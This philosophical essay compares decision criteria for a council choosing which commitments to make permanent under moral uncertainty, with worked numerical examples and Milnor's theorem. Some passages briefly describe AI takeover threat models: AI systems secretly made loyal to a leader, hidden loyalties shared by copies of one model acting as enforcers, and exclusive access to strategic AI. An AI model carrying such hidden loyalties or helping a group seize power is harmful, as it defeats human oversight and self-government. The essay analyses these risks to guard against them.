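A council can also learn about the danger from how long it has survived it. In *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013) studied an investment opportunity that grows more valuable over time but may vanish at any moment. The rate at which it vanishes is either high or low, and the longer the opportunity lasts, the more likely the low rate becomes. They predicted that a wider gap between the two rates would make people wait longer, and that vagueness about which rate applies would make people who dislike ambiguity wait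 less. In their laboratory experiment, people waited longer in both situations. This is evidence about how people behave, but it doesn't show that they were right to wait.

In the two-theory model, suppose r is either 0.1 or 0.6, with equal probability, and stays the same from round to round. The average is 0.35, so one round of waiting is worth 48.75, slightly less than Division. But if the council survives the first round, the probability it assigns to the lower risk rises from 50 to 69 per cent, and a second round would then be worth about 56. Including that option raises the value of the first round to about 50.7, which makes waiting slightly better than Division. Survival would be weaker evidence of low risk if a group could prepare a seizure in secret, because the danger might be growing while nothing happened.

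### Paying not to know

Good's theorem fails for some rules that use imprecise probabilities. Bradley and Steele change the urn example so that each urn holds ten marbles, with ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. Before anyone learns which urn the marble comes from, the probability of black is exactly one half, and the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, a widening called dilation. Under the lowest-value rule, the bet is now worth −1, so a person declines it and gets nothing. Someone who foresees this will pay almost 1 to avoid finding out. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld described similar cases in 2008, and Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that ignoring information can be better because it avoids dilation.

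The same could happen to the council. Suppose it gives theories A and B equal credence and can adopt a charter that gains 3 points if A is right and loses 1 if B is. An adviser offers to say which theory is right, but nobody knows how reliable the adviser is. After either answer, the council's credence in A could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the lowest-value rule, the council would adopt the charter if it heard nothing and reject it whatever the adviser said, so it would accept a small loss to keep the adviser quiet.

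Bradley and Steele compare a person with imprecise beliefs to a committee. One member is certain that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another that they are all in the second. Each would welcome the information if they alone controlled the bet. But if the committee uses the lowest-value rule, both know that it will decline the bet whichever urn comes up, so they agree to pay to avoid the information.

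Maximality does somewhat better. Bradley and Steele prove that it always permits gathering free information, though it may also permit paying to avoid it. After each finding, a committee member's preferred choice is still permitted. Learning could therefore turn out at least as well as not learning by that member's standards, so the committee can't unanimously reject it. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better, but maximality still gives a council no reason to keep investigating.

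Good's theorem also assumes that whoever receives the information will use it properly. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure they will update their beliefs correctly can be rationally required to refuse free information. This matters a great deal when successors do the learning. In the two-theory model, suppose that successors who discover the truth commit permanently to the right theory with probability s and to the wrong one otherwise. If there is no risk of seizure, waiting beats Division only if s is above 0.5. With a 10 per cent risk of seizure and q at 0.5, s has to be above 0.61.

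Information can also mislead people who can't tell exactly what their evidence is. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* retells an example about an unmarked clock whose hand points to 1, 2, 3 or 4. A glance rules out only the position opposite the hand, and the viewer doesn't realise which position that is. If the hand is at 1, the viewer's evidence leaves 4, 1 and 2, so an even number seems twice as likely as an odd one. If the hand is at an even number, an odd one seems twice as likely. A viewer who bets on whichever seems likelier is therefore sure to lose. Moral intuitions could mislead a council in a similar way if people regularly misjudge what their intuitions establish.

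### Plans that the council would reverse

A rule is dynamically inconsistent if people who follow it make a plan and later reject it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, identifies new information and changing opportunities as two possible sources of inconsistency for people who anticipate regret. Both can make minimax regret dynamically inconsistent.

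Suppose the council expects a new argument that will raise its credence in one of the two theories from 0.5 to 0.75, but doesn't know which. It could plan to fix whichever theory the argument favours. If A is right, the argument will favour A with probability 0.75, so the plan has an expected regret of 25 under A, and likewise under B. Dividing has a regret of 50, so the council chooses the plan. The argument then favours A. Fixing A now has a maximum regret of 100, because B could still be right and minimax regret doesn't use credences. Dividing still has a regret of 50, so the council abandons the plan and divides everything.

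Disappearing options can have the same effect. Adding the suffering-minimising order to the example's original four options changed the minimax regret choice from Short list to Division. Suppose the council votes for Division while all five options are available but needs a year to put it into effect, and during that year the suffering-minimising order becomes impossible to build. The minimax regret choice is then Short list again, even though the council had already rejected the option that disappeared.

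Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that it isn't clear whether regret calculations should include options that are no longer available. If they do, Halpern and Leung can identify when a form of consistency is guaranteed. In this example, including the lost option would preserve the vote for Division. The council would then be making a permanent choice partly because of an option that nobody can take any more.

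The order in which the council compares options matters even if no option disappears. Stewart sets out a condition called path independence, under which choosing from smaller lists and then among their winners always gives the same result as choosing from the full list. Minimax regret violates this condition. If the council considers all five options together, Division wins. If it first compares Short list with Division, and separately compares the other three, the winners are Short list and Welfare order, and Short list then beats Welfare order.

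### Gustafsson's argument about future moral progress

Sequences of choices also cause problems for rules that avoid comparing theories. Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favourite Theory partly because it needs no common unit, but Gustafsson (2022) rejects it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*.

Suppose someone gives two theories equal credence and is about to learn which of them a new argument supports. The argument will raise that theory's credence by ε, where ε is less than one quarter. They will then face a choice. The bold option scores 5 under the newly favoured theory and 1 under the other, while the safe option scores 4 under both. Under My Favourite Theory, they choose the bold option whichever way the argument goes. Seen from the start, the expected score under either theory is

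5(½ + ε) + 1(½ − ε) = 3 + 4ε

which is less than 4. With ε at 0.1, it is 3.4. Always choosing the safe option would have been better in expectation according to both theories. This conclusion needs no common unit, because it compares the plans under one theory at a time.

The argument also applies to My Favourite Option, the Borda count and variance normalisation when they use only the options available at each choice. With two options, normalisation removes the difference between a theory that stands to lose 3 points and one that stands to lose only 1. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the last two methods for theories without a common unit, so this is a significant problem for their position.

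Gustafsson gives a more complicated version in which a separate random event determines the stakes, and the same methods fail. This addresses a possible objection to the simpler version, that its stakes conveniently depend on which way the argument goes.

The robust criteria don't all fail in the same way. With a fixed unit, minimax regret picks the safe option both times, because the safe option's largest regret is 1 and the bold option's is 3. Under robust satisficing, the council picks the safe option if it accepts a score of 4 under each theory. If it requires a 5, it picks the bold option both times and does worse in expectation under both theories. A defender of satisficing could reply that a council that really needs a 5 should take the gamble.

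Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value may still be the best approach, even if the exchange rate between theories is arbitrary. This approach avoids the problem as long as people keep the same exchange rate throughout. For a civilisation, that would mean asking later councils to keep an arbitrary rate chosen by an earlier council.

### Predicting successors or binding them

Philosophers have two main remedies for these reversals. In sophisticated choice, people predict what they will do later and choose the best first step given that prediction. In resolute choice, people adopt the best overall plan and keep to it, even if another action looks better when the time comes.

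The difference is large in the case of the new argument. Suppose the risk of seizure is 0.2. A resolute council waits and follows the argument, which is worth 0.8 × 75 = 60 under each theory. A sophisticated council using minimax regret foresees that its successors will use the same rule and divide everything whatever the argument shows. Waiting would then be worth only 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the council divides everything now and gets 50. It commits permanently because it can't rely on its successors to use what they learn.

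Bradley and Steele defend sophisticated choice with the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the sirens' song would make him jump into the sea. A council might similarly make a rule permanent to stop its successors from doing something terrible. But Circe had warned Odysseus that the song would drive him mad. The council has no comparable way to tell whether successors who reject its values have gone mad or learned something. If it treats every change of values as madness, it can use sophisticated choice to argue for making everything permanent.

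Resolute choice restores much of the value of information. Ye argues that more free evidence is always preferable for people who are certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. Evidence makes more plans available. Somebody who checks the weather forecast can still plan to take an umbrella or leave it at home regardless, but can also plan to take it only if rain is forecast. Ye's principle covers some decision theories for which Good's theorem fails.

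Gustafsson has two objections to resolute choice. In his example, a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would have to ignore the new moral evidence. He also finds it hard to see why plans made at one moment should have authority over all later moments. A plan that tells people to follow the better argument avoids the first objection, but the second is much stronger between generations. Unlike a person keeping their own resolution, successors would be keeping one made by people who knew less than they do.

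Later people might also refuse to follow a resolute council's plan, so the council would need some way to enforce it. It could instruct a constitutional AGI, of the kind that might preserve a set of values, to enforce a procedure instead, such as a long period of reflection before anyone makes a final choice. That would leave the choice of moral theory open, but somebody would have to specify what counts as a better argument and who judges it. If the enforcement worked, later people could not correct a mistake in that specification.

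## Which commitments each criterion would make permanent

The table shows which of the example's four options a council would choose under each criterion. Where a criterion uses credences, the table assumes equal credence in each of the three views. As before, p is the chance that later deliberation goes well.

| Criterion | Choice | Openness index | A change that alters the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
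| Expected value, p = 0.5 | Short list | 0.80 | Credence in total welfare above 0.59: Welfare order (0.05) |
| Maximin | Division | 0.25 | 40 points off every total welfare score: Welfare order (0.05) |
| Minimax regret | Short list | 0.80 | A suffering-minimising order joins the list: Division (0.25) |
| Robust satisficing, threshold of 50 | Division | 0.25 | Threshold of 51: Short list or No commitment (0.80 or 1.00) |
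| Robust satisficing, thresholds of 80, 40 and 40 | Short list | 0.80 | Threshold of 85 for every view: No commitment (1.00) |
| Lowest expected value, p from 0.1 to 0.9 | Division | 0.25 | p at least 0.2: Short list (0.80) |
| Hurwicz mixture, h = 0.5, same range | Short list | 0.80 | h above 0.85: No commitment (1.00) |
| E-admissibility and maximality, same range | Division, Short list or No commitment | 0.25, 0.80 or 1.00 | p at least 0.2: Division drops out |
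| Robust decision making, at least 55 under every view | Short list, if p is at least 0.38 | 0.80 | Prohibitions that usually fail when needed: No commitment (1.00) |

Short list comes up often, but the example treats it as one package and doesn't specify the prohibitions. A real council could adopt them one at a time, and might want some and not others. Suppose a prohibition costs c points if deliberation goes well, because it gets in people's way, and saves b points if deliberation goes badly. It then raises the expected score if

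p < b/(b + c)

For the whole Short list, b averages 30 and c averages 8.3, so the limit is 0.78. A single prohibition could have a much higher or lower limit.

### A bar on permanent rule

This item would forbid any person or group from holding power that later people can't take away. In November 2026 Forethought warned that unconstrained control of sufficiently powerful AI could let one person or a small group take over. MacAskill describes three dangers, drawing on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution, or hide undetectable loyalties in them. A small group could also get exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Among other remedies, MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several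 suppliers.

People who put self-government first would support the bar almost by definition, although it would also stop a population from freely voting for a permanent ruler. Supporters of the suffering-first view have reason to fear whoever seizes absolute power. Under total welfare, the bar is a useful safeguard, but it would rule out Welfare order if one group had to run it.

Suppose the bar loses 1 point and saves 25 under every view, so the limit on p is 0.96. If p is between 0.1 and 0.9, the bar raises the expected score under every assignment in the credal set, so a council using maximality must prefer it to No commitment. The same council could either adopt or reject the whole Short list. If the bar and No commitment are the only options, the council also adopts the bar under maximin and minimax regret.

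Under robust satisficing, the result again depends on the threshold. The bar raises No commitment's three bad-case scores from 20, 5 and 15 to 45, 30 and 40. With the bar, two more cases pass at a threshold of 40, but no more pass at 50. At 90, the bar does worse than No commitment because it lowers the good-case score under total welfare from 90 to 89, just below the threshold.

If the bar excludes one of the 20 acceptable arrangements, its openness index is 0.95. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a group when most minds are digital. Permanent human ownership of digital minds would be permanent rule by a group, but if digital minds had full voting rights, they would soon outnumber human voters and decide everything. If the bar didn't settle this, whoever interprets it would decide the most important case.

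### Safeguards against extinction

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example where a permanent commitment to preventing human extinction is a mistake, even though extinction would close off every arrangement on the council's list. In it, terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times.

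The essay splits the effect of a policy x into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the value of the future if people avoid it, and b marks what would happen without the policy. If K_b is 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4 points.

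The example is meant as an objection to Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but it is also a problem for maximin and minimax regret. Suppose the council treats "terrorists would kill everyone" as a separate case. Without the government, the score is 0 in that case and 100 otherwise. With the government, the score is 95 in both. Under either rule, the council forms the government however unlikely the attack is. Under robust satisficing, it does so with any threshold up to 95. A council maximising expected value forms the government only if the risk is above 5 per cent. Under maximality, a council whose credal set runs from 1 to 10 per cent may form the government or not.

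A world government that dissolved after the dangerous century would be worth having, because losing 5 per cent of one century's value is trivial if the future is very long. If the 1 per cent risk returned every century for six centuries, the chance of surviving all six without a world government would be 94 per cent, and even the permanent government would be better than none. A six-century government would be better still, but it is doubtful that a government that strong would dissolve on schedule.

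If total welfare is what matters, humanity's survival is worth protecting as long as the future is likely to be good. Self-government also requires that humanity survive, but people who care most about it would much rather have narrow rules about dangerous pathogens, which leave nearly every arrangement open, than a world government.

The suffering-first view is the hardest to reconcile with a permanent safeguard against extinction. An empty universe contains no suffering, so on a strict version of the view, extinction could score close to 100 and the safeguard could be the worst item on the list. Milder versions would support the safeguard. MacAskill roughly estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. Even at ten times the weight, a future with eleven units of happiness for each unit of suffering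 is better than extinction.

### A ban on the worst treatment of humans and digital minds

The worst score in the example is 5, which No commitment gets if suffering-first is right and deliberation goes badly. A permanent ban on torture and similar treatment is meant for that case. It would also forbid groups from carrying out threats of cruelty made for extortion.

Suppose the ban raises that 5 to 35 and changes nothing else. Under maximin this is an improvement, because the lowest score for "No commitment" rises to 15. That score is in the self-government case, so the bar on permanent rule is the natural next addition. A council using maximin could build a list this way, addressing the worst remaining case each time, though it would still prefer "Division" until every case reached 50.

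Under minimax regret, the ban makes no difference. Making no commitment has a largest regret of 70, which occurs if total welfare is right and deliberation goes badly, and the ban doesn't affect that case. A council that maximises expected value gains 10(1 − p) points from the ban. For a robust satisficer, the ban adds one case that meets the threshold if the threshold is between 6 and 35, and otherwise adds nothing. A council using minimax regret could therefore be indifferent to preventing torture because it has a larger regret elsewhere. This is odd, and it seems a good reason not to judge single prohibitions by minimax regret alone.

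People who value total welfare would mostly agree with the ban on the worst treatment, but might want exceptions where some suffering makes much more happiness possible. People who value self-government would support the ban where the worst treatment includes enslavement, since slaves can't govern themselves.

Drafting the ban is difficult because nobody knows which digital minds can suffer, or what harms them. Today's lawyers might forbid copying or pausing a mind, which could turn out to be harmless, and overlook something terrible that has no human equivalent. The council could make the ban permanent but leave the tests for suffering revisable, since they depend largely on facts that people may discover later. This approach is compatible with MacAskill's recommendation that decisions about what rights to give AIs be temporary. It leaves almost all arrangements open, but it also gives whoever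 revises the tests a lot of power.

### Who gets space

A permanent allocation of space would lock in more than any of the previous candidates, because nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Adherents of total welfare would want galaxies to go to whoever will fill them with happy beings. Adherents of suffering-first would worry about distant settlements where nobody could stop cruelty, and want to attach the ban to any grant of territory. Adherents of self-government would object that people alive today would be dividing up places where others will live.

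Under maximin, the council would divide space, just as it chose Division in the example. Under minimax regret, it would also divide space if it could set the shares by the stakes formula. Expected value favours delay if the council has a reasonable chance of learning more and a low enough risk of losing control in the meantime.

*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) helps assess that risk by considering two ways a leader could exclude rivals. The leader could occupy the best orbits and lunar sites, but this would add only 5 to 7 per cent (roughly $49–73 billion) to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar space industry. Or it could put interceptors in orbit to destroy rockets as they launch. This would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, which the United States could afford, but rivals could launch more rockets than the system could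 destroy, attack the interceptors or threaten war on Earth.

Stone and colleagues estimate about a 5 per cent chance that expansion into space gives the first mover a decisive advantage, about an 85 per cent chance that it gives the first mover a large lead from which rivals can still recover, and a 10 per cent chance that power in space follows power on Earth. With a 5 per cent risk of seizure, the waiting condition in the two-theory model favours delay if the council has more than about a 5 per cent chance of learning which theory is right. The 5 per cent risk covers only one route to control, so the total risk of seizure is higher. Given the 85 per cent chance of a large lead, delay could also give one country a much stronger position when negotiations begin.

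Doing nothing about space isn't neutral. *Two commons, one pattern* (Wood, 2026) argues from the history of the oceans that places that belong to everyone tend to go to whoever arrives first with the means to use them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty. A 2015 US law lets American companies own what they extract.

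MacAskill would therefore restrict early claims without settling who should eventually own what. One suggested rule would bar any country or company from harnessing most of the Sun's output, or claiming most of the reachable galaxies, this century. Another would take effect only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a clause that would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. *Beyond Existential Risk* also suggests an explicitly temporary ban on settlement.

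### Permanent shares for rival moral views

A council could give each moral view a permanent share of the resources, in proportion to its credence in that view, instead of choosing one use for them all. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with the example of Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. According to one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and according to another, she should support local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory.

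Proportional shares have one clear advantage over the example's Division, which gives each theory an equal share. If philosophers split total welfare into two versions, Division would give the two versions together half of everything. Proportional shares would keep their combined share the same, because the two versions would divide the original credence.

Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that the simple rule fails in two kinds of case. In the first, the choice can't be split, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. In the second, the shares cancel out. Suppose Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which tells her to fund contraception. Giving half to each would leave the population unchanged. Both theories agree that malaria nets do some good, so she should buy those instead. Permanent shares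 could cause the same waste on a larger scale if adherents of total welfare used their share to create vast populations and adherents of suffering-first used theirs to prevent this.

Kaczmarek and colleagues treat moral uncertainty as a bargain between imaginary representatives of each theory. Lloyd shows in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that the terms of the bargain matter. In Lloyd's example, an investment banker has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. Each theory says that its preferred charity does five times as much good per dollar as the other. If h is the percentage of the money that goes to health, the expected score is 260 + 0.8h, so a banker who maximises expected value gives everything to health.

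Bargaining can support a 60–40 split, but the result changes if one theory has diminishing returns. Suppose that without a deal a lottery would pick one theory to decide, with a 60 per cent chance for health. If value under the health theory rises with the square root of its share, a certain 36 per cent is as good as the lottery, because √0.36 is 0.6. The standard Nash bargaining formula then gives health about 50 per cent instead of 60. A theory with diminishing returns gets less because holding out for more would add less value under that theory. Lloyd proposes a property rights theory that supports the 60–40 split. Lloyd also considers the objection that splitting might just be a bias, since investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money into bonds. Lloyd finds the intuition about moral theories more robust on reflection.

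All of these proposals work better for a donor than for a permanent settlement. Permanent shares would preserve the credences people had when they signed. If later evidence raised the council's credence in one theory from 50 to 90 per cent, that theory would still get half. People who value self-government would also object, because their descendants couldn't move resources when they changed their minds. Adjustable shares would solve this, but rival groups would then have a reason to create new citizens who shared their views.

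Rival powers might still want an early deal. MacAskill points out that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. Such a deal is possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a side that is sure of winning doesn't need to insure against losing. The deal is worth less to people who value each additional share as much as the last. Someone who cares only about total welfare would value half the galaxies for certain the same as an even chance of all of them.

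The parties could also bet on which theory is right. Suppose two camps each have 0.6 credence in their own theory and 0.4 in the other's. Controlling all the resources would be worth 100 to a camp if its theory is right and 10 if it is wrong, because it would then be spending them on a mistake. A guaranteed half is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5, or 32, to each camp. An agreement to give everything to the camp whose theory proves correct is worth 0.6 × 100, or 60, to each. The camps would need a judge that both trusted, perhaps an advanced AI, and would have to sign before learning the answer. The need to sign beforehand is the best argument for making at least one large commitment early. But people would be signing when they understand least, so it would be sensible to limit how much anyone can stake.

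### Expiry dates on every major law

MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution should need reauthorisation after a fixed period, such as 20 years. Thomas Jefferson argued similarly in a letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Jefferson's argument would lose its force if people never died. MacAskill answers that, over long enough periods, people should treat someone's future self as if it were a different person.

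Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. Temporary terms might likewise help win agreement on an AGI project or a space treaty, though Intelsat's members weren't deciding who would control the world.

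The length of a term is harder to set when some citizens are AIs. If they think a thousand times faster than humans, they would experience 20 calendar years as 20,000 years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead end after a certain amount of computation, but then anyone with enough computers could make the law end sooner.

The main objection, which MacAskill raises, is that groups might spend huge resources competing for influence when renewal is due. Good laws can also lapse. If a prohibition on torture came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each time, it would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000.

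Adherents of suffering-first would want to exempt prohibitions from expiry dates, while adherents of self-government would welcome expiry dates almost everywhere. Under total welfare, whether a law should expire depends on whether later people are more likely to correct a bad law or abandon a good one, and a council maximising expected value would ask the same question. A council using minimax regret would compare the harm of being stuck with a bad law with the harm of losing a good one, which favours expiry dates for space claims and permanence for a ban on torture. Councils using maximin or the lowest-value rule would mainly see the danger in each renewal. Robust decision making fits expiry dates best, because each date is a scheduled chance to revise the plan.

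A rule that all laws must expire is itself a law. If it expires too, a later government can let it lapse and then pass permanent laws. If it doesn't, the council has made one permanent commitment in order to forbid all others.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

Some proposals aim for a good position from which to choose later. Forethought describes viatopia as a waystation and compares it to a teenager getting a good education before knowing what to do with their life. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* contrasts this with utopianism, which aims for a final state, and with protopianism, which could encourage people to pursue short-term gains that make the long term worse.

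In the long reflection, one version of viatopia, people settle the major moral questions before doing anything irreversible. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that in 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. Some thinkers now take seriously the idea that AI could complete the reflection in weeks or months.

Torges thinks this confuses two processes. AI can greatly speed up learning, where there are facts to discover, but not what the essay calls becoming, which is changing what one values. Suppose an AI simulates someone's future and reports that, after enough thought, they would want to fill the world with a particular crystal. They still wouldn't want the crystal until they had gone through the experiences that change people's values, which take about as long as a human life.

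The distinction matters more for rival camps than for an uncertain council. If there are moral facts, the council may mostly need to learn them, and Torges accepts that AI could help with that. Members of a camp would have to change what they value, and learning that they are wrong may not be enough to bring that about.

An earlier post in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter estimated that reflection could take months if people defer to AI advisers, or thousands of years if they insist on reflecting for themselves. Torges replies that deferring on values would hand the whole future to versions of ourselves who might want a world we neither understand nor care about. The warning is fair, but slow reflection could lead to the same world, even if people chose each step.

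A long reflection also needs very strong security. In the two-theory model, even a council certain to learn the truth should wait only if the chance of a seizure in the meantime is at most one half. At an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, the cumulative risk reaches one half after about 690 years. A 10,000-year reflection would need an annual risk below 0.007 per cent. A council that wants to reflect for that long has to make its protections close to permanent, whatever it decides about values.

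### Germany's unamendable articles

Germany already has something like a short list of permanent commitments. Article 79(3) of its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. Parliament can change almost everything else with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, and has amended the Basic Law more than 60 times.

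The same few words, written after a dictatorship, have allowed very different rulings. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let the state intercept communications without telling those affected or letting them go to court. Three judges dissented, holding that the amendment violated the protected principles. In 2009 the court ruled that these principles prevent parliament from merging Germany into a European federal state, and that only the German people could decide to do so, by adopting a new constitution.

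The list also isn't permanent in the sense used here, because under Article 146 the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to respect the same principles. The list has lasted less than 80 years, and no one who controls an army has tested it.

### Objections to a short permanent list

The German rulings suggest how a short list might come to lock in more over time. Every new case gives the interpreter a chance to extend the list, and later governments may add items. If each permanent prohibition excluded 5 per cent of the acceptable arrangements that remained, four would leave 81 per cent and fourteen would leave less than half. The council could reduce this risk by forbidding specific acts instead of requiring good outcomes, and by banning permanent additions to the list. That ban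 would also stop wiser people from adding an item that today's council had missed.

MacAskill notes that the obvious arrangement for a project building superintelligence is to give its governing board the final say wherever the AI's constitution is unclear, and whenever anyone wants to change it. If the constitution is a short list of vague principles, the board could have the final say most of the time. Precise wording would leave the board less discretion but would suit new circumstances poorly. Judges with limited terms, like Germany's, are a reasonable compromise, although a stored AI that kept the founders' understanding of the constitution would be more predictable.

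The enforcer is a bigger problem, because an institution strong enough to stop anyone from seizing permanent power could seize it itself. Dividing the job among several enforcers helps if they are independent. Suppose three enforcers each have a 10 per cent chance of turning against the list, and any action needs two of them. The chance that at least two turn is 2.8 per cent. But if all three run on copies of the same AI model, a hidden loyalty could turn them all at once, and the chance is back to 10 per cent, so it matters that governments buy their AI from several suppliers.

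Finally, almost every item conflicts with at least one moral theory. A believer in one rightful ruler would reject the bar on permanent rule, and a strict adherent of suffering-first might reject the extinction safeguards. Combining items into a package can sometimes avoid this problem. The table gives invented gains and losses for three items.

| Item | Total welfare | Suffering-first | Self-government |
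| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar on permanent rule | −2 | +5 | +20 |
| Safeguards against extinction | +20 | −5 | +5 |
| Ban on the worst treatment | −3 | +25 | +5 |
| All three | +15 | +25 | +30 |

Each item has an opponent, but the package as a whole is an improvement by the standards of all three views. Rival camps could agree to it as a trade, and a council unsure which of the three is right would improve its expected score whatever credence it gave each one. The package still offers nothing to someone who believes in one rightful ruler, so the council would have to overrule that view and should admit that it is doing so.

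### Fixing some things to keep the rest open

Making no permanent commitments can leave later people with less choice, because someone else may then seize power and decide everything for them. Suppose the bar on permanent rule excludes one in 20 acceptable arrangements and reliably prevents a takeover. It then leaves more arrangements open on average than No commitment if the chance of a takeover is above about 5 per cent. For the whole Short list, that threshold was 21 per cent. A council that cares mainly about openness therefore has a good case for adopting the bar, but a weaker case for each further item.

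The economist Robin Hanson doubts that openness can be protected without unacceptable drawbacks. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him arguing that many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war. This is a strong objection to a reflection that forbids all irreversible change, but a weaker one to a list that forbids only a few acts and lets languages, customs and economies change as they always have.

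Even a council that fixed only a method of moral inquiry could get the method wrong. MacAskill argues that an AI system with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about morality might correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. The same may be true of institutions, as long as their rules allow people to revise the method as well as its conclusions.

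## Why the criteria disagree and how to choose among them

Using the same invented scores, a council would choose Division under maximin and Short list under minimax regret. There is a limit to how far one criterion can combine the strengths of both. In the early 1950s the mathematician John Milnor proved that several modest requirements for choosing without probabilities contradict each other, so every rule has to break at least one.

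### Milnor's theorem

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for RAND, treated these decisions as games against nature, an opponent whose move the player can't predict. Most later writers use the version he published in 1954. In plain words, his main requirements are:

- Ordering: the options form a single, consistent ranking.
- Symmetry: the labels of the options and cases make no difference.
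- Dominance: an option that scores higher than another in every case ranks higher.
- Continuity: if one option is strictly better than another, small enough changes in the scores leave it better.
- Common scale: changing the unit or the zero point for all the scores at once makes no difference.
- Menu independence: adding an option doesn't change how the others rank against each other.
- Even shifts: if every option's score in one case rises or falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.
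- Splitting: dividing one case into two identical ones makes no difference.
- Mixing: if two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as choosing either.

The four rules in the table meet the first five requirements. Under equal weighting, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, the council picks the option with the highest average score across the cases. Hurwicz's rule here takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst scores. The first three columns follow Cordone's (2024) lecture notes, *Decision Methods and Models*.

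| Rule | Menu independence | Even shifts | Splitting | Mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | meets | violates | meets | meets |
| Hurwicz | meets | violates | meets | violates |
| Minimax regret | violates | meets | meets | meets |
| Equal weighting | meets | meets | violates | meets |

The example has already shown two of these failures. A council using maximin switched to Welfare order when every total welfare score fell by 40, and one using minimax regret switched to Division when a hopeless fifth option joined the list. Equal weighting fails when philosophers split one theory into several versions. Short list wins with an average of 62.5 across the six cases, but if they split total welfare into three versions with identical scores, Welfare order wins by 64 to 63.5.

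Hurwicz's rule violates mixing. Suppose one option scores 100, 0 and 0 in three cases and another scores 0, 0 and 100. With equal weight on the best and worst scores, each option is worth 50. A coin toss between them has expected scores of 50, 0 and 50, so it is worth only 25.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a short proof of a closely related result. With one extra step at the end, it also shows why Milnor's requirements conflict:

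1. In two cases, option A scores 2 and 1, and option B scores 1 and 2. By symmetry, they are equally good.
2. Split the second case into two identical ones. A now scores 2, 1, 1 and B scores 1, 2, 2. By splitting, they are still equally good.
3. Add option C, which scores 2, 2, 1. These are B's scores in a different order, so B and C are equally good. By menu independence, A and B are still equally good, so A and C must be too.
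4. But C matches A in two cases and beats it by a point in the other, so that extra point is worth nothing.
5. By symmetry and even shifts, an extra point in any single case is worth nothing. An option that scores 1, 1, 1 can therefore rise to 2, 2, 2, one case at a time, without getting any better. This contradicts dominance.

Gustafsson stops at the fourth step because he uses a stricter form of dominance, under which an option that is never worse and sometimes better must rank higher. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret violate it. Under maximin, for example, A and C tie because each has a lowest score of 1. Comparing the next-lowest scores would break the tie in C's favour, but that version of the rule violates splitting.

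Critics have long objected that equal weighting depends on how people divide up the cases. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule has this problem. One remedy would be to count two cases as different only if some possible option would have different results in them, but he concedes that this would probably create a huge number of cases.

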